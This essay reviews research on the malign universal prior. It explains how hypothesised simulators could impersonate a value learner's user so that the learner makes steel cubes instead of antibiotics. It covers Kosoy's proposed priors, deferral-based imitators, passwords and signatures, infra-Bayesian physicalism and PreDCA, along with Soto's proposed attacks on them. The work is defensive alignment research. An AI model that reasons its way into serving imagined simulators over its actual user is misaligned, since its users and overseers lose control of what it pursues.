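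The penalty would also apply only to simulators the designers had foreseen. Unless the designers knew at least as much about likely simulators as the learner eventually would, the learner might come to believe in some they had missed.

### Separate standards for physics and bridge rules

The simulators' advantage comes largely from their short bridge rule, so Kosoy sketched a prior that wouldn't favor short bridge rules. She noted that the laws of physics are probably short to describe but may take a huge amount of computation to run. A bridge rule that turns light into pixel values is quick to compute, but describing exactly how one camera does it takes many bits. Her prior therefore weighs physics by the length of its description and the bridge rule by how much computation it needs.

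It does this with a finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of states and reads symbols one at a time. A table tells it which state to enter next, given its present state and the symbol it has just read. To draw a hypothesis from the prior:

1. Draw a program from the universal prior. This is the physics.
2. Choose a number of states, $n$, with probability proportional to $n^{-1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is a very small positive number.
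3. Build an automaton with $n$ states and fill in its table at random.
4. Feed the program's output through the automaton. What comes out is the predicted observation stream.

The small $\alpha$ in the second step makes large automata common. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, the chance of getting between one and two million states is only about 7 per cent lower than the chance of getting between one and two thousand. Kosoy's idea was that every hypothesis now has a large allowance for its bridge rule, so a simple bridge rule gives simulators no advantage. In the invented budget, ignoring the bridge rules would reduce the ordinary hypothesis from 650 bits to 250 and the simulation hypothesis from 550 to 520, making the ordinary hypothesis 270 bits shorter.

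She hoped to prove that two agents in the same universe, with roughly the same information, would reach similar beliefs under this prior as $\alpha$ approached zero. The new prior differs from the universal prior by at most a constant factor, which theorists usually ignore. But as Kosoy observed, the simulators' advantage is also a constant factor.

Christiano had tried something similar, but "giant" universes caused a problem. A very short program can run all possible programs in turn. If bridge rules carried no complexity penalty, a hypothesis could use that program as its physics and let the bridge rule pick out whichever computation it needed, without being penalized for any of the details.

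Kosoy answered that her bridge rules aren't free. To select a program $n$ bits long, the automaton would need about $n$ particular states. If these have to turn up by chance in a random automaton with $m$ states, there are roughly $m^n$ ways to place them, and each of their $2n$ table entries has a $1/m$ chance of being right. The probability is about

$$\frac{m!}{(m-n)!}\,m^{-2n} \approx m^{-n}.$$

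With $n = 10$ and $m = 1{,}024$, this is 2<sup>−100</sup>. The universal prior would give a ten-bit program a weight of 2<sup>−10</sup>, so specifying the computation in the physics takes far fewer bits than selecting it with the bridge rule.

The same estimate also seems to count against the ordinary hypothesis, because a real camera's bridge rule needs particular states too, unless many different automata would work equally well. Simulators could write their message plainly enough for a single state to pass it on. By Kosoy's formula, specifying one state out of 1,024 takes about 10 bits and specifying ten takes about 100, so simulators that needed one state would keep an advantage over a camera that needed ten. Kosoy offered the prior as a sketch, and it would need a proof that simulators can't gain this advantage.

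Christiano worried mainly that an attacker would find a gap unless the designers got nearly everything right. He saw the proposal as an attempt to write down the "right" universal prior, and bridge rules are only one of the ways he thinks such attempts will predictably be wrong. Others are the choice of programming language and the failure to consider which observers somebody would bother to simulate.

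Kosoy thinks many gaps would be harmless. If the prior mistakenly favors universes with some peculiar feature, it gives extra weight to simulators from those universes. But those simulators have probably evolved to share the bias, so they would also target universes with that feature. This would make them a less competitive explanation of our universe, which lacks it. The argument relies on a guess about how evolution shapes a civilisation's beliefs, and it doesn't cover a bias that favors the simulators' universe without affecting their choice of targets.

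Christiano preferred to make the learner as good at reasoning as any attacker inside its hypotheses. If simulators noticed that certain decisions were especially important and simulated only those, the learner should notice this too and give extra weight to its real decisions of that kind. The designers then wouldn't have to find every flaw in the prior beforehand. Kosoy said she did not understand the proposal and asked whether he had written it up.

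### Making the subject unpleasant

Byrnes would rather keep the AI from thinking about the subject at all. He finds it hard to imagine being more than 95 per cent confident in any argument about what other universes contain, because he would always suspect that he shouldn't be thinking in those terms. That much doubt would not protect the factory's learner. If the stakes are equal, the learner makes cubes whenever the odds for the simulation are better than even, and at 95 per cent they are 19 to 1.

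Byrnes proposed shaping the AI's motivation. The AI would have a concept of "rethinking what the world is made of because of an argument about which observer I am", and it would find thoughts that matched this concept unpleasant. If such a thought was also attractive, for instance because the AI needed some philosophy to finish a task, the AI would stop and ask a person for clarification, and the answer would adjust what counted as a match. Byrnes did not claim that this would be enough for a superintelligent machine, but he thought it might be good enough for an earlier system that people used to help build a safer one.

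Kosoy replied that she could imagine using something like a technique she calls antitraining for this, but that it was "not trivial". She also thought that Byrnes's doubts came from not knowing metacosmology, since a theory that explained the constants of nature would be much harder to dismiss.

Byrnes was also optimistic because Kosoy is a capable general reasoner, and he asked why studying metacosmology would lead an AI to obey simulators if it would not lead her to. Kosoy answered that the conclusion depends on who is considering the argument. Simulators have a reason to target a powerful AI but hardly any reason to target a user such as a milkmaid, so the AI and its user could both reason well and reach different conclusions. Giving the AI human-like habits of thought would not change this, because simulators would still have a reason to target it.

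An aversion of this kind could stop a learner that reaches Mu by thinking about other universes, as the amnesiac being in the chalk circle does. It would be less effective on a learner whose world model is a black box, because that learner could give weight to a program containing Mu without having a thought that matched the forbidden concept. The concept would also be hard to define precisely. For example, astronomers reason about which observers could exist when they correct for being able to observe the universe only from a place where life is possible.

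### Asking a human when hypotheses disagree

Byrnes's AI asks for help when it has mixed feelings about a thought. A learner could also ask whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. Michael Cohen and his colleagues used this idea to design an imitator, a machine that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator calls the human with the remaining probability.

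Suppose the ordinary hypothesis predicts that the human will order antibiotics next with probability 0.99 and cubes with probability 0.01, while a simulation hypothesis predicts the reverse. The imitator orders each product itself only with the lowest probability that either hypothesis gives it, which is 0.01 for both products, so it calls the human with the remaining probability of 0.98. The human orders antibiotics, which makes the simulation hypothesis improbable before anyone has made cubes.

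Having the imitator stop and check is a good defence against simulators who change what the user will do. These simulators gain influence only by making a false prediction at an important moment, which is when the imitator is likely to check. The defence works even though the simulation hypothesis is more probable, provided that the ordinary hypothesis is also a leading one.

At odds of 8 to 1 it easily would. Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that the odds are 2<sup>100</sup> to 1 or more. The imitator would then have to consult hypotheses with as little as 10<sup>-30</sup> of the top hypothesis's weight, and call the human whenever any of them disagreed. If the number of calls grew in proportion to the odds and the human answered one every second, the imitator would need around 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> years of help.

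Computing power would also be a problem. Christiano expects efficient methods, such as those for training neural networks, to run a single hypothesis most of the time, so consulting all the others could multiply the computation needed by the same enormous factor. Kosoy is more hopeful because a malign hypothesis must itself be efficient, yet it somehow keeps track of both its own world and the world it is attacking, so perhaps a learner could do that too. One of her suggestions is to train a second model to make the opposite of each prediction and see whether it is much harder to train than the first.

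A learner that stops to ask must also be able to tolerate the delay. Christiano raised the possibility that many such systems would stop at once. In response, Kosoy proposed starting with a single AI project that researches how to organise the world, instead of relying on people to supervise trillions of robots.

Deferral depends on the hypotheses making different predictions about something the learner will observe. Cohen and Christiano considered what happens otherwise in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (Cohen, 2019), which describes a reward-seeking agent shut in a room with a human operator. Cohen noted that a false model's predictions about actions the agent never takes go untested, and Christiano added that such a model can keep the agent from taking those actions by predicting low rewards for them.

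Exploration can expose a model like this. Cohen had a human do the exploring, because a machine that explored enough might try killing everyone to check whether that produced high reward. But no amount of exploration would expose the muman, because it responds to every action, tried or untried, exactly as the human would.

The imitator never calls anyone about the muman. If both hypotheses predict an order for antibiotics with probability 0.99 and an order for cubes with probability 0.01, the lowest probabilities for each order add up to one, which leaves no probability for a call. This is harmless for an imitator, because it copies what the human would do and the muman would do the same. It becomes dangerous when a learner infers why the person ordered antibiotics and acts on that inference.

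The designers could make a value learner compare the hypotheses' recommendations instead of their predictions. The ordinary hypothesis recommends making antibiotics and the simulation hypothesis recommends making cubes, so the learner notices the disagreement and asks the user what to make. The user replies "antibiotics". As before, this answer leaves the odds at 8 to 1.

If the learner treats the reply as evidence about what the user wants, it makes cubes. If it is designed to obey the reply as an order, the real factory makes antibiotics, and the muman fails to change what it makes. Obeying the reply is a defence, but it means the learner no longer uses what it has inferred about the user whenever a muman might want something different. Since mumans could want almost anything, the learner would have to ask about almost everything, and its user would be back to writing down goals one at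 a time.

### Passwords and signatures

A user might try to guard against counterfeits by proving her identity with a secret password. She and the learner could agree on it when the factory opens, and she would type it before every request. A rival company that gained access to the keyboard wouldn't know the password, so its messages would fail the check.

The muman does know it. A simulation hypothesis keeps its weight only if it reproduces everything the learner has observed, and the password is one of those observations. Under both hypotheses, the correct password arrives with the request. Writing $S$ for the simulation hypothesis and $O$ for the ordinary one, as before, the odds after the learner has checked it are

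$$\frac{P(S \mid h)}{P(O \mid h)} = \frac{8}{1} \times \frac{P(\text{correct password} \mid S)}{P(\text{correct password} \mid O)} = \frac{8}{1} \times \frac{1}{1} = \frac{8}{1}.$$

A longer password gives the same result. If the user chose it by tossing a coin 40 times, a program for either hypothesis may need 40 extra bits to specify the password, so the two programs still differ in length by the same amount.

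The learner's memory of the password doesn't help either. Kosoy told Filan that an agent which allows for being simulated can't simply trust its memory, because someone might have started the simulation with those memories in place. The learner may remember agreeing on the password on the factory's first day, but under the simulation hypothesis, the simulators supplied that memory too.

In ordinary use, digital signatures are much stronger than passwords. The user's computer holds a private key, which it uses to compute a different signature for every message. The learner holds a matching public key that can check signatures but not produce them. Someone who had recorded all the user's earlier messages still couldn't sign a new one, because working out the private key would take far more computation than anyone can perform.

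A signature from the user could expose only simulators who neither simulate her laptop nor have the computing power to break her private key. They would get the next signature wrong, and the learner would reject them. Simulators who compute the user's office also compute her laptop, including the key. Those who compute only what reaches the learner could try to work out the private key from the public one. We couldn't feasibly do that, but the universal prior doesn't penalise a program for running a long time, so a civilisation inside a program might have all the time it needed.

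A fingerprint reader or a second camera pointed at her desk would not expose a muman in an accurate simulation, because the simulators would compute that input too.

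## Does it help to define the user by a place in the physical world?

Passwords, signatures and extra cameras all add patterns to the observation stream, and simulators who compute the stream also compute those patterns. The learner could instead define the user by their place in the physical world, but only if its hypotheses describe that world from outside its own viewpoint.

Kosoy and Appel proposed a framework for such hypotheses, called infra-Bayesian physicalism. An agent that reasons this way is called a physicalist agent. Kosoy then used the framework to design a protocol that would let an AI identify its user and learn what that user wants. The framework has exact definitions and some theorems, but the protocol is still informal, and the argument that it would resist simulators depends on an unproved conjecture.

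### How a physicalist agent finds itself

A physicalist hypothesis describes a physical universe across all of space and time, without reference to anybody's inputs. It also assigns an output to every program, because the agent can't run them all to check. Marcus Ogren (2025) uses the example of 7 × 9 in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*. An agent that has not done the multiplication might consider both 42 and 63 possible.

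Beliefs about physics and beliefs about programs are connected. If somebody types 7 × 9 into a working calculator, the display will show whatever the answer is. Kosoy and Appel use this connection to define the bridge transform, a mathematical operation that determines which programs a hypothetical universe is running. It compares how the universe would be if a program gave one output with how it would be if the program gave another. If the two differ, the universe is running the program; otherwise, nothing in the universe depends on the program's output, so the program is not running. If the two are probability distributions that partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the program is running.

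The agent applies this test to its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers what would happen if its program, given a red room as input, raised its left hand or its right. If the universe would look different in the two cases, the program is running somewhere in it with a red room as input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one. If the program isn't running anywhere in a universe, the agent can more or less ignore that universe.

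This test would not work with ordinary probabilities. An agent that is certain 2 + 2 = 4 cannot compare a universe where the answer is 4 with one where it is 5. Kosoy says that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the bridge transform counts more or less every program as always running. The agent therefore needs Knightian uncertainty, which means holding a set of probability distributions without judging which is more likely. For example, it might believe only that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.8. An infra-Bayesian agent judges each action by its worst expected result over the set, so a bet that pays 10 if it rains is worth 2 to it.

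### What happens to the long bridge rule

A Cartesian hypothesis must include its own instructions for finding the camera and reading it. A physicalist agent uses the same search for every hypothesis and already knows the program it is searching for, so these instructions don't count towards any hypothesis's length. In the invented bit budget, the ordinary hypothesis is then 270 bits shorter than the simulation hypothesis.

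The towel problem also disappears, because in a physicalist hypothesis the exception for a dark camera has to be written in physical terms, which takes hundreds of extra bits.

Physicalism also changes how the agent counts simulations. Kosoy told Filan that it makes no difference whether a universe runs one copy of the agent with a certain input or 80, because nobody can say exactly what a copy is. Two servers in different rooms might seem to be two copies of an AI, but the count is less clear if the servers stand side by side, or if a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. Wei Dai's Adversaria gained a factor of a trillion by running a trillion simulations of the same planet. For a physicalist agent, simulations that give it the same history count only once, so that factor disappears.

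Running many different simulations could make the simulator hypothesis more probable. In the budget, it takes 370 bits to specify that the simulators chose our universe and this camera, so any one simulation they choose has a 1 in 2<sup>370</sup> chance of matching this AI's history. If they ran 2<sup>k</sup> different simulations, the chance that one of them matched would be up to 2<sup>k</sup> times higher, which would save the hypothesis up to $k$ bits. They would need 2<sup>270</sup> simulations, or about 2 × 10<sup>81</sup>, to make it as probable as the ordinary hypothesis. Their universe may be large enough to run that many, and a simplicity prior does not penalise a universe for its size. Physicalism therefore removes the advantage simulators get from short bridge rules, but it does not rule simulators out.

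Simulators also can't save effort by giving the agent false memories and starting the simulation halfway through. Under Kosoy and Appel's definition, the agent is responsible for its action after a history only if the universe really ran the agent's program at every earlier step of that history. To influence the factory's learner, Mu would have to simulate it from the day the factory opened. Kosoy and Appel call this part of the definition tentative.

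The agent's goals could reintroduce a bridge rule. A utility function about antibiotics needs a way to tell which arrangements of particles are antibiotics. Kosoy and Appel note that if each hypothesis supplied its own translation from physics to the things the agent values, hypotheses with short translations would regain an advantage. Simulators could then write a description of a well-stocked pharmacy into their electron spins. To avoid this, Kosoy and Appel make value depend on which programs the universe runs and what those programs output. A selfish agent would care about the inputs its own program receives, while an agent that wanted diamonds would care about computations of the physics that defines a diamond.

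This also lets an AI and a person have the same utility function, because all physicalist agents have utility functions over the same domain. Ogren points out that each Cartesian agent's rewards are defined over its own actions and observations, so it is hard even to say what it would mean for two such agents to want the same thing.

### From finding itself to finding its user

An agent that has located its own program must still identify whom to serve. In 2022 Kosoy proposed a protocol called PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), an overview of her research programme, updates the protocol and renames it Physicalist Superimitation. A superimitator pursues the same goals as the agent it imitates, but much more effectively.

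A precursor is an agent that could have prevented the AI from existing by acting differently. The engineer who switched on the factory's learner is a precursor. A cat that could have chewed through the power cable is also a precursor, if a cat counts as an agent. Agents whose existence depends on what the AI does are not precursors, so the AI can't build an agent that is easy to please and make it the user.

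In its original form, PreDCA examines the precursors in each hypothesis. If any precursor is definitely neither a human, an animal nor an earlier AI, PreDCA discards the hypothesis as a probable simulation. Otherwise, it works out which precursors are human and combines their utility functions. Under the factory's simulation hypothesis, Mu could have prevented the learner's program from running by declining to run the simulation. Mu is therefore a precursor, and PreDCA discards the hypothesis, however likely it was.

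The test is difficult to apply if Mu is certain to run the simulation under a hypothesis. Supposing that Mu does something else then contradicts the hypothesis, so the protocol has nothing to compare. Kosoy suggested applying the test to vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave Mu's choice open.

The protocol also has to avoid discarding the true hypothesis. If our universe contains distant aliens who could have invaded Earth before anyone built the learner, they are precursors too. Kosoy wanted a classifier that would label these aliens irrelevant, Mu malign and humans benign, perhaps using a rough model of the human brain, but she acknowledged that she had no concrete plan for building one. Martín Soto, an alignment researcher who summarized and critiqued PreDCA, thought that a model of human cognition would have to be very precise to be useful, because an AI that considers a huge range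 of hypotheses will find some with attackers who closely resemble humans.

Kosoy also wanted to select the person using the AI, not every human who could have prevented it. Her method looks for a short, tight causal loop between the AI and its user. The protocol measures how much another agent's observations would reveal about the AI's outputs, and how soon, if the AI briefly chose those outputs at random. If the AI displayed eight random bits, the person reading the screen would receive all eight, someone listening from the corridor might receive one, and someone in another city would receive none. The protocol measures the other direction, from the person to the AI, in the same way, although a camera can't record every nerve signal in the person's brain.

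The 2023 post describes an AI that is turned on in a room with its user. The user can see everything the AI outputs, and the AI can see much of what the user does through a camera. No other agent interacts as closely with the AI during its early history. The designers would have to make sure that the room contained nothing else, such as an insect, that the protocol might count as an agent.

| | PreDCA as first described | Physicalist Superimitation |
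|---|---|---|
| Whose values the AI serves | Human precursors, combined | One user |
| How it finds them | It classifies the precursors | It looks for a short, tight causal loop |
| When it discards a hypothesis | When the hypothesis contains a hostile precursor | When the hypothesis contains several users or none |

The 2023 specification omits the search for hostile precursors. Kosoy had told Soto that she no longer thought the model of human cognition or the mechanisms for weeding out attackers were necessary, because she now expected the AI and its user to agree about simulations.

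Physicalist Superimitation handles well the case where the technician plays back a log of old messages after the user has gone home. The playback doesn't react to the AI, so there is no loop between them. The AI also serves the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

### Reading values off a program

Once the protocol has selected a user, it has to infer what that user wants. Kosoy's approach starts by measuring how good the user is at achieving a candidate goal. Let $U(\pi)$ be the utility that results if the user follows policy $\pi$, a complete rule for what to do in every situation, and let $\pi^{*}$ be the policy the user really follows. Then

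$$g(U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi}\left[\,U(\pi) \ge U(\pi^{*})\,\right],$$

where $\pi$ is a policy drawn at random. If only one random policy in 1,024 would do as well as the user does, $g$ is 10 bits. The protocol then weights each candidate utility function by

$$\Pr(U) \propto 2^{\,g(U)-K(U)},$$

where $K(U)$ is again the length of its shortest description. A utility function scores well if it is simple and the user is very good at satisfying it.

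Suppose "she wants antibiotics" takes 40 bits to describe, and only one random policy in 2<sup>100</sup> would produce as many antibiotics as the user's. This goal scores 100 − 40 = 60. "She wants to do exactly what she does in every situation" fits perfectly, but it might take 500 bits to describe, and a random policy might match it with probability 2<sup>−500</sup>. It scores 500 − 500 = 0, so the protocol gives it 2<sup>60</sup> times less weight. Armstrong and Mindermann had argued that behaviour and simplicity alone cannot reveal a person's preferences. Kosoy disagrees, partly because such contrived goals usually fail this kind of test. Her first conjecture about when a utility function can be recovered uniquely was false as stated, though other versions might be true.

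In a physicalist hypothesis, the user is a program, and the hypothesis determines what that program would do with any input. The protocol can therefore consider what the user would do in other situations, as well as what the user has already done. This helps with the hostage who reads out a statement at gunpoint, because the AI can consider what the hostage would have said without the gun.

It also means the AI would understand a muman perfectly. A muman that asks for antibiotics as a disguise would ask for steel cubes in some situation where it didn't need the disguise. Its policy as a whole is therefore better at getting cubes than antibiotics, and the AI would correctly infer that the muman wants cubes. A learner that interpreted behaviour the same way in every world would have ignored this hidden motive and made antibiotics.

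Physicalist Superimitation chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over all the hypotheses it has kept. In each hypothesis, it counts the utility of whoever is the user. This is the same kind of average that led the factory's learner to make cubes. If the muman hypothesis survived and still had odds of 8 to 1, the factory would make cubes again. So the protocol works only if it prevents hypotheses with counterfeit users from retaining significant weight.

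### Why the AI and its user might agree

Kosoy doesn't expect physicalism to make every simulation hypothesis improbable. She hopes the AI will believe in simulators only if its user would too.

Two Cartesian agents can disagree about simulators even if both reason well. The amnesiac being in the chalk circle, whom Kosoy calls the Holy One, finds the simulation hypothesis more convincing than a milkmaid in the same world does. If the milkmaid came to believe in simulators, she would probably believe in different ones, which had some reason to care about milkmaids. This is a problem for a value learner because the AI is in the Holy One's position and its user is in the milkmaid's.

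Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior and know each other's conclusions cannot continue to disagree. Kosoy told Filan that this doesn't help Cartesian agents, because they don't really have the same prior. Two of them may use identical formulas, but each agent's formula refers to that agent's own observations.

She conjectures that physicalist agents would satisfy a theorem of this kind. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states it informally: if two infra-Bayesian physicalist agents live in one universe, begin with similar priors and see mostly the same evidence, their beliefs will end up similar. An earlier version, which Kosoy gave in a comment on PreDCA, lists the conditions separately. The agents:

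1. share the same physical universe;
2. have a tight causal relationship, so that each can see what the other sees;
3. have no privileged location in the universe;
4. start from similar or compatible priors;
5. perhaps also have similar utility functions.

She imagines simulators who want to influence Alice but have no interest in Bob. Alice watches Bob closely, so they can't produce her observations without simulating him too. Bob is also a physicalist, so he thinks he might be in any universe that runs his program with his history, even if the simulators included him only to influence Alice. Alice and Bob therefore give that universe similar credence.

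If this is right, an AI that watches its user closely can't come to believe in simulators that the user would reject given the same evidence and enough thought. Every hypothesis it ends up with would include the user and the causal relationship that identifies them as the user. The AI might still conclude that it was in a simulation, but the real user's program would be in the simulation too, and the AI would serve that user's values.

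The conjecture remains unproved. In the comment that lists the conditions, Kosoy acknowledges that the fifth might make the result a "useless tautology". An AI that learns its values has no utility function until it has identified the user. If the theorem requires the AI and the user to have similar utility functions, it guarantees that the AI will learn the right values only if it already has them.

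Kosoy also sees a way it might work out, based on a result about FairBot, a simple program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots play each other, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both find the proof and cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Agreement between an AI and its user might support itself in a similar way, although she offers this only as a vague analogy. The 2023 statement of the conjecture does not mention utility functions, but without a proof nobody knows whether the condition is necessary.

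The argument also works only if the user is a physicalist agent, and it is unclear whether humans are. If humans are Cartesian agents, they might reject simulation hypotheses that the AI accepts. Kosoy has considered designing an AI that privileges its user's viewpoint instead of its own, but said in 2023 that this was at a very early stage.

The priors also have to be similar. Kosoy expects the AI's prior and a person's to differ about as much as two versions of the universal prior written in different programming languages. She thinks this wouldn't matter if every mistake were reversible, because the agents would have time to learn. But some mistakes are permanent, and she allows that the protocol might need to rely more on the user's own prior.

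### Can simulators still take the user's place?

Kosoy proposed finding the user by their causal loop with the AI, but warned that this probably wouldn't remove the need to detect hostile agents, because a simulation hypothesis might be "cleverly arranged" so that a hostile agent was the user.

Soto suggested that simulators could do this by altering tiny details of the simulated world from moment to moment, so that the AI's observations depended on their actions. They could also run the simulation slowly, which would let them read the AI's outputs before the simulated human could see them. Their loop with the AI would then be tighter than the human's, and the protocol would select them.

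Kosoy replied that the protocol counts every agent whose loop with the AI is within some threshold as a user, not only the agent with the tightest loop, and discards any hypothesis that contains more than one user. Suppose the threshold is one second. If the human's loop with the AI takes 0.6 seconds and the simulators' takes 0.1, both count as users, so the AI discards the hypothesis.

Soto then asked whether the simulators could push the human beyond the threshold, leaving only themselves inside. Kosoy said they could not, because the AI would reject a simulation that got any visible detail wrong. The simulators therefore have to reproduce the whole exchange between the AI and the human, and can't weaken the feedback between them.

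Soto objected that this holds only if the AI already knows every detail of its surroundings. Simulators could change anything it didn't yet know, such as some parts of the user's brain, so that information took longer to travel around the loop. Kosoy answered that a small delay would still leave the user within the threshold. For example, a delay of 0.2 seconds would bring the human's loop to 0.8 seconds, so the AI would still count two users.

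Kosoy was more concerned about a simulation that contains only a rough version of the user. The protocol might not recognise this version as an agent, which would leave the simulators as the only user. She suggested extending the definition of an agent to include rough versions. Alternatively, any version good enough to fool the AI might have to be a real agent with similar goals, and then there would be no problem. She thought settling this would probably require more of the mathematics. Soto accepted that the threshold seemed to cause problems only if the simulated user was rough.

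The exchange was about simulators who exist alongside a simulated human. A muman replaces the human, so the AI may find exactly one agent in the loop, and that agent wants cubes. The simulation must still compute something that responds to the AI as the human would, but Kosoy's reply doesn't show that this thing has the human's values.

The bridge transform offers a partial answer, though Kosoy doesn't apply it to mumans. Suppose the muman runs an exact copy of the human's program in its head and types the output. If the program had given a different output, the muman would have typed something different, so by Kosoy and Appel's definition, this universe is running the human's program. Both the human and the muman are then in a loop with the AI, and the protocol discards the hypothesis because it contains two users.

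A muman could escape this by predicting the keystrokes without running the whole program. In answering another of Soto's objections, Kosoy explained why such a shortcut would not count as a human. Soto worried that the bridge transform detects which outputs a universe has information about, not which programs it runs. In his example, one program searches for a contradiction in a mathematical theory. A second program simulates a person in a room who receives an electric shock if a computer finds that contradiction, and reports whether the person screams. The two programs give matching answers, so a universe that runs only the search also contains the answer to the second program. Soto asked whether the protocol would detect a person in pain in this universe.

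Kosoy said it would not. A simulated person produces many outputs from moment to moment, but a universe that runs only the search contains just one bit of those outputs. By the same reasoning, if a muman uses a shortcut to predict keystrokes, its universe contains the keystrokes but not the person who would have typed them.

The defence therefore depends on whether somebody could imitate a particular person well enough to fool the AI through its sensors without running that person's program. A crude imitation could be enough if the AI received only a few typed requests a day, but a camera and microphone in the same room as the person would make imitation much harder. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges the problem of low-fidelity users but says it is unclear whether they would work, since the AI would have to be unable to tell them from the real user. It again suggests an agent detector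 that accepts rough simulations. If such a detector could find the muman's crude model of the human, it might count the human as a second user and discard the hypothesis, but no one has yet defined such a detector.

The same gap affects the agreement conjecture, which requires the AI and the user to share most of their evidence. Only the user knows what she is thinking. Her program doesn't run in a universe where a muman has replaced her, so she can rule that universe out, just as the farmer in Matolcsi's story knew that he existed. The AI can't rule it out this way, because its own program does run there. Kosoy's argument covers this case only if simulating the AI's observations requires simulating the user in detail.

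More generally, Soto thought that no procedure designed by people could weed out every kind of attack, because the AI has to search an enormous range of hypotheses to find the true one. Kosoy replied that cryptographers also face an enormous range of attacks, yet they have protocols that resist all of them under certain assumptions. She hopes to turn her informal arguments into a theorem of the same kind. Soto conceded that the variety of possible attacks doesn't make a defence impossible.

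### Can a Cartesian agent learn to be a physicalist?

Designers might not need to build a physicalist agent, because a Cartesian one might discover physicalism by itself. People seem to have made a similar shift when they stopped putting the Earth at the centre of the universe.

Kosoy sketched how this might happen. One of the hypotheses in a Cartesian agent's prior could itself be a physicalist agent. It would reason about the world from outside and use what it learned to predict the Cartesian agent's observations. Its goal would be to maximize the probability that the Cartesian agent assigned to it. It would have to be computationally simpler than the Cartesian agent, which would make it less capable. She speculated that people reason about physics in this way and that the extra effort might help explain why science took so long to develop.

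AIXI couldn't do this. Kosoy explained to Filan that a physicalist hypothesis has to refer to the agent's own source code, and because AIXI is uncomputable, its source code would be infinitely long, making the hypothesis infinitely long too. An agent with access to a computer might avoid this problem if the computer could run a short version of the agent's program.

A Cartesian agent that learned physicalism might have some protection against simulators, but Kosoy worries that this could be "out of the frying pan and into the fire". The agent would give weight to a hypothesis that was itself an agent with its own goals. That hypothesis would have to predict well to become more probable, but nothing would make it care about the user. Kosoy expects two physicalist agents with the same utility function to agree, but two that developed inside different Cartesian agents would have different utility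 functions and might behave very badly. She had not worked out detailed examples.

She told Filan that building an agent as a physicalist from the start would still have some advantage. Even if it didn't, anyone analysing a Cartesian agent would need to understand physicalism, because the agent might settle on a hypothesis very different from what its designers expected.

### Worlds that are better not to run

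For several years, physicalist agents had a more basic problem as value learners, because they couldn't represent some ordinary human values. The original framework required every utility function to obey the monotonicity principle, under which, roughly, running more programs can never make things worse.

Kosoy illustrated the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. A universe where it has neither must be at least as bad as any other, and one where it has both must be at least as good as any other. The agent therefore cannot prefer not existing to being in the green room. Similarly, the destruction of the whole universe is always the worst possible outcome, and creating an additional world can never do net harm, however much its inhabitants suffer.

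Many people would rather prevent a life of torture than add it to the universe, so an AI bound by the principle couldn't fully adopt their values. In 2023, Kosoy considered letting the AI translate a user's values into a form that obeyed the principle. The AI would then ignore any harm the user saw in certain programs merely being run. She hoped this might not matter much, since the AI would have no strong incentive to run those programs.

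The requirement came from the bridge transform, which could establish that a universe was running a program but could never rule out that it was running others. An infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worst case its hypotheses allow. If it considered some programs terrible to run, the worst case would always include them, whatever it did.

Ogren describes a new version, the conservative bridge transform, which removes this restriction. It starts from the possibilities that the old version allows and keeps those in which the universe runs only the programs its physics requires, along with some others needed for consistency. The agent no longer has to plan as though every terrible program might be running, so its utility function can count some programs as bad. Ogren proves that the new transform always produces a valid hypothesis about which programs are running, and that applying it to such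 a hypothesis returns the same hypothesis.

Kosoy once called monotonicity by far the biggest issue with the framework, but now describes it as seemingly solved. A physicalist AI could therefore represent a user who would rather prevent a life of torture than create it. But it could represent a muman's values just as well, so it still needs a reliable way to tell its user from the muman.

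## Does the argument apply to learners that could be built?

The universal prior cannot be computed and nobody has built a physicalist agent, so the muman is a practical concern only if a learner that people could build would reason in a similar way. Such a learner would need hypotheses that include simulators, a preference for short descriptions (or some other rule that makes simulators likely), a step that infers its user's values, and enough control over the world to act on what it infers.

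### Which learners meet these conditions?

Current assistance games do not include the possibility that the human player is really a simulator. AssistanceZero has an enormous number of possible reward parameters, but all of them describe what the human player might want.

A universal prior with a limit on running time would exclude simulators too. A commenter under *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* pointed out that programs containing simulators would contribute nothing to any version we could run, because we have far too little computing power to run one until it produces its output. Another participant argued that a learner doesn't need to run these programs, because it could work out by general reasoning what they would probably contain.

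Kosoy's claim that most realistic designs are vulnerable relies on this kind of reasoning. She thought that even a fairly rational human, given a compelling reason to believe in Mu, would act as if Mu were probably simulating them. She argued that any realistic AI's environment is far too complex for the AI to emulate, so the AI has to reason about it abstractly. A machine that can discuss astronomy and philosophy can certainly represent Mu abstractly, but that ability doesn't give it a reason to believe in Mu.

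A preference for short descriptions might be the reason. Some practical methods include this preference explicitly. *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), for example, ranks hypotheses by how simple they are and how well they fit the data. Researchers disagree about whether trained neural networks have a similar preference. One participant in a debate argued that deep learning only adjusts the parameters of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, so theories about short and long programs don't apply to it. Someone else hoped this was roughly right, because they thought a true simplicity prior would be dangerous.

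*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) connects the two more closely. But even a network that predicted text almost as well as Solomonoff's method might not assign the same probabilities to hypotheses about simulators. The muman's influence depends on how a learner divides probability between hypotheses that predict the same text, and two learners can make identical predictions while dividing that probability very differently.

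Few systems in use infer a particular user's values as a separate step. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of earlier answers. This teaches the chatbot what the raters liked, but the training method includes no hypotheses about who the raters were. Learners that use inverse reinforcement learning do infer values, but if they interpret behaviour the same way in every world, an exact imitation of the user has no effect on them. The vulnerable learners are those that use everything they believe about the world to infer their user's motives, as they would have to if the user were a hostage.

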